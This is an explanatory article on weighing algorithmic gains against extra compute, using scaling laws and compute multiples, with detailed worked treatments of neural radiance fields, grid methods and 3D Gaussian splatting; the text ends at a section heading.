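# When new methods beat more compute: radiance fields, diffusion models and distillation

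## How can a gain from a new method be weighed against a gain from more compute?

Machine learning systems, which learn tasks from examples, improve mainly when developers put more computing power behind an existing method or find a better one. Some new methods have brought gains that would have been very expensive to get from hardware, even if computing power tends to win in the end, as the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". These methods include neural radiance fields and Gaussian splatting, which rebuild a three-dimensional scene from photographs; diffusion models, which make images or text by starting from noise and removing it step by step; and distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. Researchers usually measure the size of such gains in computing power, because that unit applies to both methods and machines.

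### Basic terms

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network as a model made of layers of interconnected nodes, which learns patterns from data by adjusting the connections between them. The network's adjustable numbers are called parameters, and a large model has billions of them. During training, the network processes examples, and an algorithm adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the network's errors. Inference means running the trained model, for instance to answer a question. A developer pays for training once and for inference every time somebody uses the model.

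Most of this work runs on GPUs (graphics processing units), chips first designed for computer graphics that do many calculations in parallel. Compute is the amount of calculation needed to train or run a model, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication.

Language models read and write in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) used a collection of web text of about 16 billion words, or 23 billion tokens. Their rule of thumb is that training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token. A model with one billion parameters that reads ten billion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10^19 FLOP, which would take a machine doing a quadrillion operations a second about 17 hours.

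Standard language models are autoregressive, meaning they generate text one token at a time, each conditioned on those before. In training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token of a real text, and the loss measures how far off its predictions were. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) gives the loss as the average of −log p over all tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss is better. With natural logarithms, a loss of 2.5 corresponds to a typical probability of about 8% on the right token, and a loss of 2.25 to about 10.5%.

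### Scaling laws

Pure scaling means improving a system by using more compute, data and parameters while the method stays the same. Its great attraction is that the results are predictable. Kaplan and colleagues trained language models that ranged from about a thousand parameters to more than a billion, on datasets from 22 million to 23 billion tokens, and found that the loss fell smoothly as each of these quantities grew. A fitted formula of this kind, which predicts a model's error from its size, data or training compute, is a scaling law. For compute the simplest form is

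L = a·C^(−α)

where L is the loss, C the training compute, a constant a depends on the method and the data, and the exponent α sets how quickly extra compute pays off. On logarithmic axes the law is a straight line.

The exponent relating loss to compute is small, so a large increase in compute reduces loss only modestly. Kaplan and colleagues estimated it at about 0.05. In *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) fitted 0.062 for autoregressive models with training budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 10^20 FLOP.

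The straight line cannot continue forever. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a fuller form, L = L∞ + A·C^(−α), where L∞ is a floor that no amount of compute can get below, and describes the law as a local empirical model, not a universal theorem. Wang and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained models at 3 × 10^20 FLOP, three times their largest fitted budget. The losses were about 1.1% higher than their floorless law had predicted, and at an exponent of 0.062 that corresponds to a difference of nearly 20% in compute. All three models missed by about the same amount, so the gaps between the methods were still within 2% of the prediction. Scaling laws therefore seem safer for comparing two methods than for forecasting either one.

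### The compute multiple

A gain from a new method can be measured as a compute multiple, which is the compute the old method needs to reach a given result divided by the compute the new method needs to reach it. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) use the same idea in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, where they count one algorithm as twice as good as another if it gets the same benchmark result with half the compute.

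In practice nobody has a pair of models with exactly equal results, so the old method's scaling law has to fill the gap. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, set out the procedure, and call the outcome the compute-equivalent gain:

1. Measure the old method's performance at training compute C.
2. Measure the new method's performance at the same C.
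3. Estimate the compute C′ at which the old method would match the new one.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Both methods must use their compute well, with a sensible balance between parameters and data. If the old method is badly tuned, the ratio overstates the new method's gain.

If loss L falls with compute C as L = a·C^(−0.06), doubling the compute multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.06), or about 0.959, a cut of about 4%. If a new method has a 10% lower loss at equal compute, the old method would need m times the compute to match it, where m^(−0.06) = 0.9. This gives m = 0.9^(−1/0.06), or about 5.8. The result doesn't depend on the constant a, which cancels out.

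The compute multiple depends on the exponent. If the exponent were 0.05, the same 10% reduction in loss would be worth 8.2 times the compute, and at 0.062 it would be worth 5.5 times. Because the exponent is so small, slight errors in it or in the measured loss cause large errors in the multiple, so a multiple given to three significant figures deserves some suspicion.

### Why one method can have several multiples

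The multiple can change with the benchmark (a standard test for comparing systems). Davidson and colleagues' extreme case is InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained further on examples of people following instructions. On tests of instruction following, the extra training helped as much as multiplying the original training compute by more than 3,900. On some other language tests the figure was more than 130, and on many there was no gain. Davidson and colleagues derived these figures from other researchers' published results and have little confidence in any single one.

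The measured compute ratio between two methods also depends on how the models are scored and where on their loss curves the ratio is taken. Wang and colleagues compared a diffusion model for text with an autoregressive one and found that the diffusion model needed 17.8 times the training compute when they scored it with an upper bound on its loss, the usual practice. When they computed the loss exactly, for the order in which the model actually fills in its tokens, the ratio for the same trained models was 12.8. They calculated that figure by taking the diffusion model's loss at 10^20 FLOP and finding the compute at which an autoregressive model reaches it. When they started from the autoregressive model's loss instead, and extended the diffusion model's curve beyond the largest run, the ratio was 10.5.

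How much compute a new method is worth depends most on scale. Anson Ho, who co-wrote *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, explained why in a February 2026 newsletter for the research institute Epoch AI. If a new method shifts the whole line of capability against compute sideways, the old method needs the same multiple of compute to match it at every scale. If the new method also changes the slope, that multiple grows or shrinks with scale. For example, if loss falls with compute at an exponent of 0.05 for the old method and 0.06 for the new one, each further 10% cut in the target loss raises the multiple by about 40%.

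Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared the transformer, the network design behind most current language models, with the LSTM, an older design for processing sequences. The LSTM needed 7.9 times the transformer's compute to reach a lenient loss target and 29 times to reach a stricter one. They estimated a factor of about 77 at the compute budgets of 2017, but this is an extrapolation, because their transformers had at most 29 million parameters. The gain from a change in training recipe can also depend on scale. Ho and colleagues calculated that training on more text with fewer parameters, as developers began to do in 2022, cut the compute for a given loss by a factor of two to four, depending on the size of the model.

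Gains from separate improvements also can't simply be multiplied together. When Gundlach and colleagues combined a set of improvements, the total gain over the LSTM was 7.9 times, whereas multiplying the individual gains would have predicted 21.7 times. The comparison depends too on which compute is counted. Ho points out that the usual accounting for a distilled model includes the compute used to train the small student but not the larger teacher, which makes the method seem to need less compute than it did.

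### Cheaper training, cheaper inference, and results out of reach

So far the gain has been in training compute. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) cites the example of image classification, where the compute needed to train a model to the level of AlexNet, the leading model of 2012, fell by 97.7% between 2012 and 2019, or by a factor of about 44.

A method can save training compute but need more inference compute, or the reverse, so Davidson and colleagues list the two separately. Asking a model to reason step by step improved results on many benchmarks as much as using more than nine times the training compute would have. It needed no extra training, but each answer took about ten times the compute. Having a second model pick the best of 100 candidate answers was equivalent to more than 26 times the training compute on a mathematics benchmark, but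 took 200 times the inference compute. The extra inference hardly matters for a single demonstration, but for a service with millions of users it can decide whether the method is used at all. Text diffusion makes the opposite trade, taking more compute to train but generating text faster.

Sometimes the old method never matches the new method's result at any size that anyone has tested, so the compute multiple has only a known lower bound. Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model taught to use a calculator and a search engine, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of facts and arithmetic. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times the compute to train, so Davidson and colleagues could write only "more than 20". If the new result lies below the old method's loss floor, no finite multiple is correct. Large multiples from long extrapolations deserve similar caution. Under the law in the worked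 example, halving the loss would take about 100,000 times the compute, so in practice scaling alone would not have achieved it.

### What waiting for better hardware would bring

A 5.8-fold gain is easier to judge against the rate at which hardware improves anyway. Epoch AI estimated that rate from the prices, specifications and sales of 24 AI chips. Between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025, the performance that buyers got per dollar grew by about 49% a year after inflation (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), which means it doubled every 1.7 years. At that pace, someone with a fixed budget and the old method would wait about 4.4 years for an equivalent gain, or between 3.5 and 5.7 years across the interval. Other gains convert as follows under the same loss law, which has an exponent of 0.06.

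| Loss reduction at equal compute | Compute multiple | Wait for hardware at a fixed budget |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2.0 | 1.7 years |
| 10% | 5.8 | 4.4 years |
| 20% | 41 | 9 years |
| 50% | about 100,000 | 29 years |

We can measure a new method's gain as the time until better chips let the old method do what the new one does today. Those chips help the new method just as much, so they do not close the gap.

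The growth behind this average was uneven. Performance per dollar grew by only about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips. The estimate also uses peak speeds from specification sheets, which real workloads seldom reach.

People who rent their compute have fared worse. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, from April 2026, reports that rental prices for Nvidia's H100 rose 40% as demand outran supply. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* found that the median hourly price rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026 for the newest group of GPUs, and fell from $1.77 to $1.06 for the oldest. The mix of chips on offer changed over those two years, and newer chips do more calculation per hour, so the price of compute rose less than the hourly price. Still, a renter who put off a project hoping for cheaper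 H100s would have lost money.

### How a lead ends

A method's lead is the time from its first public result until a rival matches or passes it, and it can end in two different ways.

The inventors of a method may lose their lead because others adopt it, but the method then keeps its advantage over older techniques. Ho's example is DeepSeek, the Chinese developer that came close to OpenAI's reasoning model o1 within months and with less training compute, possibly with help from distillation. The field had moved to a better method, and scaling the old one alone had not caught up.

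A different method can also overtake the first, as the transformer overtook the LSTM. The second method need not be new. Two methods with different exponents have curves that cross, so one that loses at small budgets can win at large ones once somebody trains it at the right size. The second method can even be the older one, given enough extra compute.

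## How does a neural radiance field turn photographs into a scene?

View synthesis is the task of using photographs of a scene to produce a picture of it from a new viewpoint. Photographs record colours but not distances, so a program has to work out the scene's shape from how objects shift from one photograph to another. It must also handle shiny surfaces, whose colour changes with the viewpoint.

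A neural radiance field, or NeRF, is a small neural network fitted to photographs of one scene, so each scene needs its own network. Given a point in the scene and a viewing direction, the trained network returns the colour and density at that point. A program draws new views by querying the network.

### View synthesis before 2020

Kerbl, Kopanas and colleagues (2023), in *3D Gaussian Splatting for Real-Time Radiance Field Rendering*, trace this research back to methods of the 1990s that interpolated between densely spaced photographs. Structure-from-motion later made looser collections of photographs usable. It finds the same physical points in many photographs and calculates where those points lie and where each camera stood. This gives a sparse cloud of points, which multi-view stereo extends into full surfaces. A program can then project the original photographs onto the surfaces and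 blend them. This often worked very well, but it left gaps where the reconstruction had missed a surface, and false objects where it had added one that didn't exist. The program also had to keep all the photographs in the GPU's memory.

Other researchers used voxel grids, which divide space into small cubes and give each one a colour and an opacity. An algorithm can adjust such a grid gradually until its renderings match the photographs, but doubling the resolution multiplies the number of cubes by eight.

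In *NeRF* (2020), Mildenhall, Srinivasan and colleagues compared their method with three leading systems. Neural Volumes predicted a grid with 128 cubes on each side, which was too coarse for details such as a ship's rigging. Local Light Field Fusion (LLFF) predicted a separate grid for every photograph. These grids took up more than 15 GB for one scene, and the shape was often wrong when the photographs were far apart. Scene Representation Networks had no grid, but assigned a single depth and colour to each line of sight and blurred details.

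### From photographs to a trained network

The method starts with the camera's position and direction for each photograph. Mildenhall and colleagues estimated these for real scenes with COLMAP, a structure-from-motion program, and already knew them for computer-generated scenes. Each pixel then corresponds to a ray, a straight line from the camera into the scene.

The network takes a position (x, y, z) and a viewing direction, and outputs a colour and a density, written σ. Density measures how readily a ray stops at a point, so it is zero in empty air and high in solid wood. Eight layers of 256 units compute the density from the position alone. One further layer of 128 units then takes in the viewing direction and produces the colour. Because only the colour depends on the viewing direction, a highlight on a polished table can move with the viewer while the table's shape stays fixed.

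This restriction helps because photographs alone do not determine a scene's shape. A wrong shape can still match the photographs if its colours vary enough with direction, a problem that *NeRF++* (Zhang, Riegler and colleagues, 2020) calls the shape-radiance ambiguity. *Mip-NeRF 360* (Barron, Mildenhall and colleagues, 2021) describes an extreme case in which a field reproduces every photograph by placing a flat copy of it just in front of its camera, but is useless from any other viewpoint.

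A network that receives raw coordinates tends to learn smooth functions, and its images come out blurred. NeRF therefore uses positional encoding, which expands each coordinate p, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, into sines and cosines of rising frequency:

γ(p) = (sin(2^0·πp), cos(2^0·πp), …, sin(2^(L−1)·πp), cos(2^(L−1)·πp))

With L = 10, the three coordinates of a position become 60 numbers. The raw coordinates p = 0 and p = 0.001 are nearly identical inputs, but at the highest frequency, 512π, the sine is 0 for the first and almost 1 for the second, so the network can easily give the two points different colours. For the viewing direction, L is 4.

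To colour a pixel, the program divides the pixel's ray into 64 equal intervals, picks a random point in each and queries a network there. Most of these points lie in empty air or behind a surface, so sampling the whole ray densely would waste much of the computation. Mildenhall and colleagues therefore train two networks. The program uses the output of the first, "coarse" network to estimate where the visible matter lies, places 128 more samples mainly in those places, and runs a "fine" network on all 192 points to get the final colour.

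### Volume rendering, with one ray in numbers

Volume rendering turns the samples into a pixel. The formula comes from computer graphics research of the 1980s and 1990s:

C = Σ T_i·α_i·c_i, where α_i = 1 − exp(−σ_i·δ_i) and T_i = exp(−Σ_{j<i} σ_j·δ_j)

Here c_i is the colour at sample i and δ_i is the distance to the next sample. The transmittance T_i is the probability that the ray reaches sample i, and the opacity α_i is the probability that a ray which has reached it stops there. The product T_i α_i is the weight of the sample's colour in the pixel.

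Suppose a ray passes through thin haze, then a red surface, then a blue wall, with one sample in each and the samples spaced 0.2 apart.

| Sample | Density σ | Opacity α | Transmittance T | Weight T·α | Colour (red, green, blue) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haze | 0.5 | 0.095 | 1.000 | 0.095 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
| Red surface | 10 | 0.865 | 0.905 | 0.782 | 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 |
| Blue wall | 20 | 0.982 | 0.122 | 0.120 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 |

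The red value of the pixel is 0.095 × 0.5 + 0.782 × 0.9 + 0.120 × 0.1 = 0.76, and green and blue are both 0.23. The blue wall has the highest density, but it contributes only 12% of the colour because the red surface hides most of it.

If the photograph has the colour (0.9, 0.2, 0.1) at this pixel, the squared error is 0.037. Every operation in the formula is differentiable, so the training algorithm can calculate how the error would change with each density and colour, and through them with each parameter of the network. Here, doubling the density of the red surface to 20 changes the pixel to (0.85, 0.23, 0.15) and cuts the error to 0.006.

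Training repeats this for batches of 4,096 random rays, usually over 100,000 to 300,000 steps. The photographs contain no labels for where the surfaces are, but rays from many cameras cross at the same points, and the field can generally match all the photographs only by putting matter where the real surfaces are.

### Results against the methods of the day

Researchers usually score view synthesis by PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio), which compares a rendered image with a real one that the method did not train on. For colours between 0 and 1,

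PSNR = −10·log10(MSE)

where MSE is the mean squared error per colour value. Ten more decibels (dB) mean a tenfold smaller squared error, and 3 dB mean about half. A score of 31 dB corresponds to a typical error just under 3% of the brightness range. In the ray above, the denser red surface raised the score of that one pixel from about 19 to 27 dB.

| Method | PSNR, eight computer-generated objects | PSNR, eight real scenes taken by phone | Training time per scene |
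|---|---|---|---|
| Scene Representation Networks | 22.26 | 22.84 | at least 12 hours |
| Neural Volumes | 26.05 | cannot handle them | at least 12 hours |
| LLFF | 24.88 | 24.13 | under 10 minutes, after training on other scenes |
| NeRF | 31.01 | 26.50 | 1–2 days |

On the computer-generated objects, NeRF beat its nearest rival by 5 dB, meaning its squared error was about a third as large. With 25 photographs per object it scored 27.78 dB, more than any rival reached with 100. Its lead was smaller on the real scenes, where LLFF did slightly better on LPIPS, a measure meant to track how similar two images look to people. NeRF's networks took up 5 MB, about one three-thousandth of the size of LLFF's grids and less than the photographs.

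Mildenhall and colleagues also tested the method with one part removed at a time. The score on the computer-generated objects fell to 27.66 without the viewing direction, 28.77 without positional encoding, and 30.06 without the two-stage sampling. Their comparison with older methods did not use equal compute, so a compute multiple can't be calculated from it.

### What one image costs

A computer-generated test image of 800 × 800 pixels needs 640,000 rays, one per pixel. Each ray takes 64 queries to the coarse network and 192 to the fine one, 256 in all, so the whole image requires about 164 million queries. The slightly larger phone images require about 195 million.

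Each query runs through the whole network, which has roughly 600,000 weights. At one multiplication and one addition per weight, that is 1.2 million FLOP per query and about 2 × 10^14 FLOP per image. Mildenhall and colleagues measured a rendering time of about 30 seconds per image on an Nvidia V100, a data-centre GPU. If a training step takes three times as many FLOP as its queries alone, the same arithmetic gives between 4 × 10^17 and 10^18 FLOP to fit one scene.

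Video at 30 frames a second would require rendering images 900 times faster. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar was improving by 49% a year. At that rate, reaching this speed on a fixed budget would take about 17 years.

### Moving the work from a network into a grid

Much of this calculation is unnecessary. The colour of a table leg depends on very little of what the network stores about a scene, yet every query uses every weight, and every training step updates all of them. Storing the scene in a grid instead uses more memory but much less compute, because each query reads only the nearest entries.

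*Plenoxels* (Yu, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2021) removed the network, 21 months after NeRF appeared. Each corner of an occupied cube in its voxel grid stores a density and 27 numbers that describe how the colour there changes with viewing direction. The values at any other point are weighted averages of those at the eight surrounding corners. Plenoxels renders with NeRF's formula and trains on the same squared error, plus a penalty on abrupt differences between neighbouring cubes. The grid starts at 256 cubes a side, and the program then discards the empty cubes and splits the others to reach 512.

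On the computer-generated objects, Plenoxels reached 31.71 dB after 11 minutes on a single GPU. A later implementation of NeRF reached 31.85 dB after 1.45 days, about 190 times as long. On the phone scenes, Plenoxels took 24 minutes instead of 1.62 days and scored 0.4 dB lower. Plenoxels was therefore about 100 to 200 times faster, at slightly lower quality, though some of the speed-up comes from custom GPU code.

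Yu and colleagues conclude that NeRF owed its success mainly to the differentiable renderer, not the neural network. When they replaced NeRF's rendering formula with the one from Neural Volumes, the score of their own grid, Plenoxels, fell from 30.57 to 27.54 dB. With 128 cubes a side, Plenoxels scored 28.46 dB, well above Neural Volumes at the same resolution, so the coarse grid explains only part of Neural Volumes' lower score. Higher resolution alone brought diminishing returns. Doubling the grid from 64 to 128 cubes a side gained 2.4 dB, while doubling it from 256 to 512 gained 1.1 dB, and each doubling multiplies the number of cubes in a full grid by eight.

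Hardware still played a part. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the ingredients of Plenoxels had existed for a long time, but fitting tens of millions of variables at once had only recently become practical for researchers in the field.

Müller, Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Instant Neural Graphics Primitives with a Multiresolution Hash Encoding*, kept a neural network but made it much smaller. Their method, Instant-NGP, addresses the waste in ordinary grids. In one scene, only 2.57% of the cubes in a 128 × 128 × 128 grid touched a visible surface. Instant-NGP uses 16 grids, from coarse to very fine, and stores their values in hash tables, which are fixed-length lists where a formula turns the coordinates of a grid corner into a slot number.

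In the fine grids, many corners share a slot. This does limited harm because a point on a visible surface strongly affects the image and so largely determines the shared value, while a point in empty air has little effect. Two points that share a slot in one grid also seldom share slots in all the others. For each position, the 16 grids supply 32 numbers to a network with about 9,400 weights, roughly one sixtieth as many as NeRF has.

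Instant-NGP scored 31.41 dB on the computer-generated objects after 15 seconds of training, against NeRF's 31.01 after a day or two. After five minutes it reached 33.18, level with mip-NeRF, an improved NeRF that trains for hours. Instant-NGP's 15-second training time was more than 5,000 times shorter than NeRF's, but not all of that speedup comes from the method, since Instant-NGP also ran on a newer GPU, used highly optimised code and skipped empty space.

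Müller and colleagues ran a fairer test, with a large NeRF-style network and positional encoding in the same fast code. That version reached 30.06 dB after five minutes, and Instant-NGP passed that score within 5 to 15 seconds. The hash tables and smaller network therefore made training to that quality 20 to 60 times faster. This is a good estimate of the compute multiple because both versions ran on the same system. The large network would have improved only slightly with longer training.

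Instant-NGP scored about 1 dB below mip-NeRF on a scene full of shiny materials, which Müller and colleagues attribute to its small network. Shared slots also leave a slight graininess. *Video2Game* (Xia, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports that Instant-NGP's quality drops in large outdoor scenes with few photographs.

### Mip-NeRF 360 and the price of quality

Outdoor scenes were also hard for NeRF, because the background can lie at any distance. Barron and colleagues designed Mip-NeRF 360 for scenes where the camera circles a central point and the photographs show the surroundings in every direction. The method leaves points within a distance of 1 from the centre unchanged and moves a point at a greater distance r to a distance of 2 − 1/r. A tree at distance 10 moves to 1.9 and a hill at 100 to 1.99, so the whole scene fits inside a ball of radius 2 and nearby objects get most of the detail.

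A large scene also needs a large network, and querying it hundreds of times per ray takes a lot of compute. Mip-NeRF 360 adds a small "proposal" network that predicts only density and finds where to sample. The large network then processes a smaller set of points once. The proposal network learns to match the large network's densities rather than the photographs, a form of distillation done while both networks train. The combined model has about 15 times the capacity of mip-NeRF and takes about twice as long to train. Together with a penalty that discourages stray floating matter, these changes cut the squared error on large scenes by 57% (3.7 dB).

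Kerbl and colleagues later compared the three methods on the real scenes that Barron and colleagues collected. These scenes are much harder than the computer-generated objects, so the scores are lower.

| Method | Training time | PSNR | Frames per second | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plenoxels | 26 minutes | 23.08 | 6.8 | 2.1 GB |
| Instant-NGP, larger version | 7.5 minutes | 25.59 | 9.4 | 48 MB |
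| Mip-NeRF 360 | 48 GPU-hours | 27.69 | 0.06 | 8.6 MB |

Mip-NeRF 360 had 38% less squared error than Instant-NGP, but it trained for about 380 times as long, and on faster GPUs. Its advantage ranged from 0.3 dB on two outdoor scenes in another collection to 4.4 dB on two indoor scenes.

More compute did little for Instant-NGP, the faster method. Its larger version trained a third longer than the basic one and scored 0.3 dB higher. Kerbl and colleagues found that the fast grid methods did not reach the best quality even with additional training.

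None of the three could render these scenes at 30 frames a second, because each still had to query many points along every ray. Gaussian splatting, published in 2023, removed that step.

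## Why is Gaussian splatting so much faster, and has its lead held?

3D Gaussian splatting, which Kerbl and colleagues published in August 2023, describes a scene with millions of small, soft-edged coloured blobs instead of a network or a grid. To draw an image, the program projects the blobs onto the screen and blends them from front to back. Each blob already has a position, so the program doesn't have to search for matter or do any computation for empty space.

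### What each Gaussian stores

Splatting starts from the same photographs and camera positions as NeRF. It also uses the sparse point cloud from structure-from-motion and places one Gaussian at each point.

A Gaussian here is the bell curve of statistics extended to three dimensions. At an offset x from its centre, its strength is

G(x) = exp(−½·xᵀΣ⁻¹x)

Each Gaussian is an ellipsoid that is densest in the middle and fades outwards. Its 3 × 3 covariance matrix Σ sets its size, shape and orientation.

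Each Gaussian has 59 adjustable numbers. Three give its position, three its widths, four its rotation and one its opacity. The other 48 describe its colour through spherical harmonics, which are smooth functions of direction, so a highlight can shift as the viewer moves. At four bytes per number, each Gaussian takes up 236 bytes. The average scene from the Mip-NeRF 360 collection took up 734 MB, or about three million Gaussians.

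A program could adjust the entries of Σ directly, but many matrices are not valid covariances. The variance has to be zero or more in every direction, a property that mathematicians call positive semi-definite. In two dimensions, a matrix with 1 on the diagonal and 0.9 elsewhere is valid. If a training step pushes the 0.9 up to 1.1, the variance along one diagonal becomes −0.1, which describes no shape at all. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, has no easy way to respect this limit. Kerbl and colleagues therefore build the matrix from two parts that are always safe to adjust:

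Σ = R S Sᵀ Rᵀ

S is a diagonal matrix of the three widths. R is a rotation matrix, which the program stores as a quaternion (four numbers that encode a rotation). Any widths and any rotation give a valid ellipsoid.

### From Gaussians to pixels

To put a Gaussian on the screen, the program computes

Σ′ = J W Σ Wᵀ Jᵀ

where W is the camera's viewing transformation and J is a linear approximation of perspective near the Gaussian's centre. Dropping the third row and column of Σ′ leaves a 2 × 2 matrix that describes an ellipse in the image. Suppose a Gaussian lies along a table leg, with a width of 0.5 along the leg and 0.01 across it, five units from a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels. If the leg is at right angles to the line of sight, the ellipse on the screen has widths of 100 and 2 pixels. A voxel grid would need many cells to cover the same strip.

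Near Gaussians hide far ones, so the program has to blend them in order of depth. Sorting separately for each pixel would be slow, and Kerbl and colleagues sort only once per image:

1. Discard the Gaussians outside the camera's view and project the rest.
2. Divide the screen into tiles of 16 × 16 pixels, and list each Gaussian once for every tile it touches.
3. Sort the whole list by tile and depth in a single pass on the GPU.
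4. Within each tile, blend the Gaussians at every pixel from front to back, and stop when the pixel is nearly opaque.

The blending formula is

C = Σ c_i·α_i·Π_{j<i} (1 − α_j)

Here c_i is the colour of Gaussian i, and α_i is its stored opacity multiplied by the value of its projected Gaussian at that pixel. A Gaussian with an opacity of 0.9 has α = 0.9 at its centre and about 0.55 one standard deviation away.

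This is NeRF's volume rendering formula. In NeRF, 1 − α_j equals exp(−σ_j·δ_j), so the product of these terms is the transmittance T_i. Three Gaussians with the opacities and colours of the haze, red surface and blue wall in the earlier example would give the same pixel colour.

Gaussian splatting is faster because it uses a different algorithm to find the terms of the sum. NeRF's 256 network queries per pixel take about 300 million FLOP. Evaluating one Gaussian at a pixel takes perhaps 30 FLOP, so a hundred overlapping Gaussians need a few thousand. The measured gain was smaller, since sorting and moving data also take time. Kerbl and colleagues rendered NeRF's computer-generated objects at 180 to 300 frames a second. That is 5,400 to 9,000 times as fast as NeRF, which took 30 seconds an image, though they used a newer GPU, the A6000.

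### How training places the Gaussians

Each training step renders the scene from the viewpoint of one photograph and compares the result with that photograph. The error is 80% average colour difference and 20% a term based on SSIM, a measure of how closely local patterns of brightness and contrast match. The program then adjusts all the parameters of the Gaussians that contributed to the image. A full run takes 30,000 steps, and the first few hundred use smaller images for stability.

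The structure-from-motion point cloud is too sparse to fill a scene, so the program must also change the number of Gaussians. Every 100 steps, it checks how strongly the error gradient pushes each Gaussian to move across the screen. A strong push usually marks an area that is not yet well reconstructed. If the Gaussian is small, the program clones it and moves the copy in the direction of the push. If it is large, the program splits it into two, each with its widths divided by 1.6. The program also removes Gaussians that are almost transparent or far too big.

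Training can leave stray Gaussians floating close to the cameras. To remove them, the program sets all opacities to nearly zero every 3,000 steps. Further training raises the opacity of the Gaussians needed to reproduce the images, and pruning removes the others.

For the computer-generated objects, this procedure started with 100,000 randomly placed Gaussians, soon cut them to between 6,000 and 10,000 useful ones, and then increased the number to between 200,000 and 500,000.

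### Speed and quality in 2023

Kerbl and colleagues compared splatting with Instant-NGP and Mip-NeRF 360. The table gives PSNR for three collections of real scenes. Training time, rendering speed and storage are averages for the first collection.

| Method | Training | PSNR, Mip-NeRF 360 scenes | PSNR, Tanks and Temples | PSNR, Deep Blending | Frames per second | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
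| Instant-NGP, larger version | 7.5 minutes | 25.59 | 21.92 | 24.96 | 9.4 | 48 MB |
| Mip-NeRF 360 | 48 GPU-hours | 27.69 | 22.22 | 29.40 | 0.06 | 8.6 MB |
| Splatting, 7,000 steps | 6.4 minutes | 25.60 | 21.20 | 27.78 | 160 | 523 MB |
| Splatting, 30,000 steps | 42 minutes | 27.21 | 23.14 | 29.41 | 134 | 734 MB |

Splatting trained in 35 to 45 minutes and matched Mip-NeRF 360's quality overall. Its PSNR was 0.9 dB higher on Tanks and Temples and about the same on Deep Blending. On the Mip-NeRF 360 scenes, its squared error was about 12% higher, but it did better on SSIM and LPIPS.

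Mip-NeRF 360 trained for 12 hours on four A100s, while the other methods ran on a single A6000, which is slower. The true gap in training time between Mip-NeRF 360 and splatting is therefore larger than the measured factor of about 70. Ordinary Python code took up about 80% of splatting's training time, and a better implementation could have reduced that.

Kerbl and colleagues report that Mip-NeRF 360 takes about 10 seconds to render a frame, while splatting renders at least 30 frames a second at 1080p. That is a 300-fold speed-up, or a little over eight doublings. At Epoch AI's rate of one doubling every 1.7 years, hardware would have taken about 14 years to bring the same gain on a fixed budget, or between 11 and 19 across the confidence interval. The measured frame rates, 134 a second for splatting and 0.06 for Mip-NeRF 360, imply a gain of about 2,200 times, which would have taken hardware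 about 19 years.

These figures partly reflect how slow Mip-NeRF 360 was. Instant-NGP is a stricter baseline because splatting, when stopped after 7,000 steps, matched its PSNR on the same GPU in slightly less training time. Splatting still rendered 17 times as fast, equivalent to about seven years of hardware progress.

### Which parts of the method matter

Kerbl and colleagues also removed one component at a time and retrained on three outdoor scenes.

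| Version | Average PSNR after 30,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Full method | 26.05 |
| No cloning of small Gaussians | 25.91 |
| Colour the same from every direction | 25.35 |
| Round Gaussians only | 25.23 |
| No splitting of large Gaussians | 23.90 |
| Random starting positions | 20.42 |
| Only the 10 front Gaussians at each pixel receive training updates | 19.19 |

Cloning adds little to the final score, but it helps training converge faster, especially on thin structures. Splitting matters mostly for the background, which a few large Gaussians would otherwise blur. Stretching the Gaussians raises the score by 0.8 dB without adding more of them.

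Image quality fell most when training started from random positions and when only some Gaussians were updated. Random positions made the squared error 3.7 times as high, mainly because the background came out badly. Some earlier point-based renderers saved time by updating only the front few points at each pixel. Applying that limit to Gaussian splatting made training unstable and lowered one scene's quality by 11 dB. The fast renderer therefore has to pass the error back to every Gaussian it blends, which it does efficiently by reusing the sorted list in reverse, from back to front.

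### Memory, popping and unseen areas

A splatted scene took up 85 times as much storage as the Mip-NeRF 360 network. Training on large scenes could use more than 20 GB of GPU memory. Rendering needs enough memory to hold the whole model, plus another 30 to 500 MB.

Sorting once per image also causes popping, a sudden change of colour as the camera moves. The program orders Gaussians by the depth of their centres, so two large ones that overlap can swap order from one frame to the next. If a red Gaussian with α = 0.6 lies in front of a blue one with the same α, red has a weight of 0.6 in the pixel and blue 0.24, and after the swap the weights reverse. The error becomes negligible when the Gaussians are about the size of a pixel.

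Splatting also leaves long streaks or blotches in regions that few photographs cover. Mip-NeRF 360 failed in such places too, producing grainy floating matter. Zhan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RDG-GS*, attribute the sharp loss of quality with few photographs partly to the starting cloud, which becomes too sparse to guide the cloning and splitting. They add depth estimates from a separate network, which can work from a single image because it was trained on many others.

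### Radiance fields kept the quality lead until 2025

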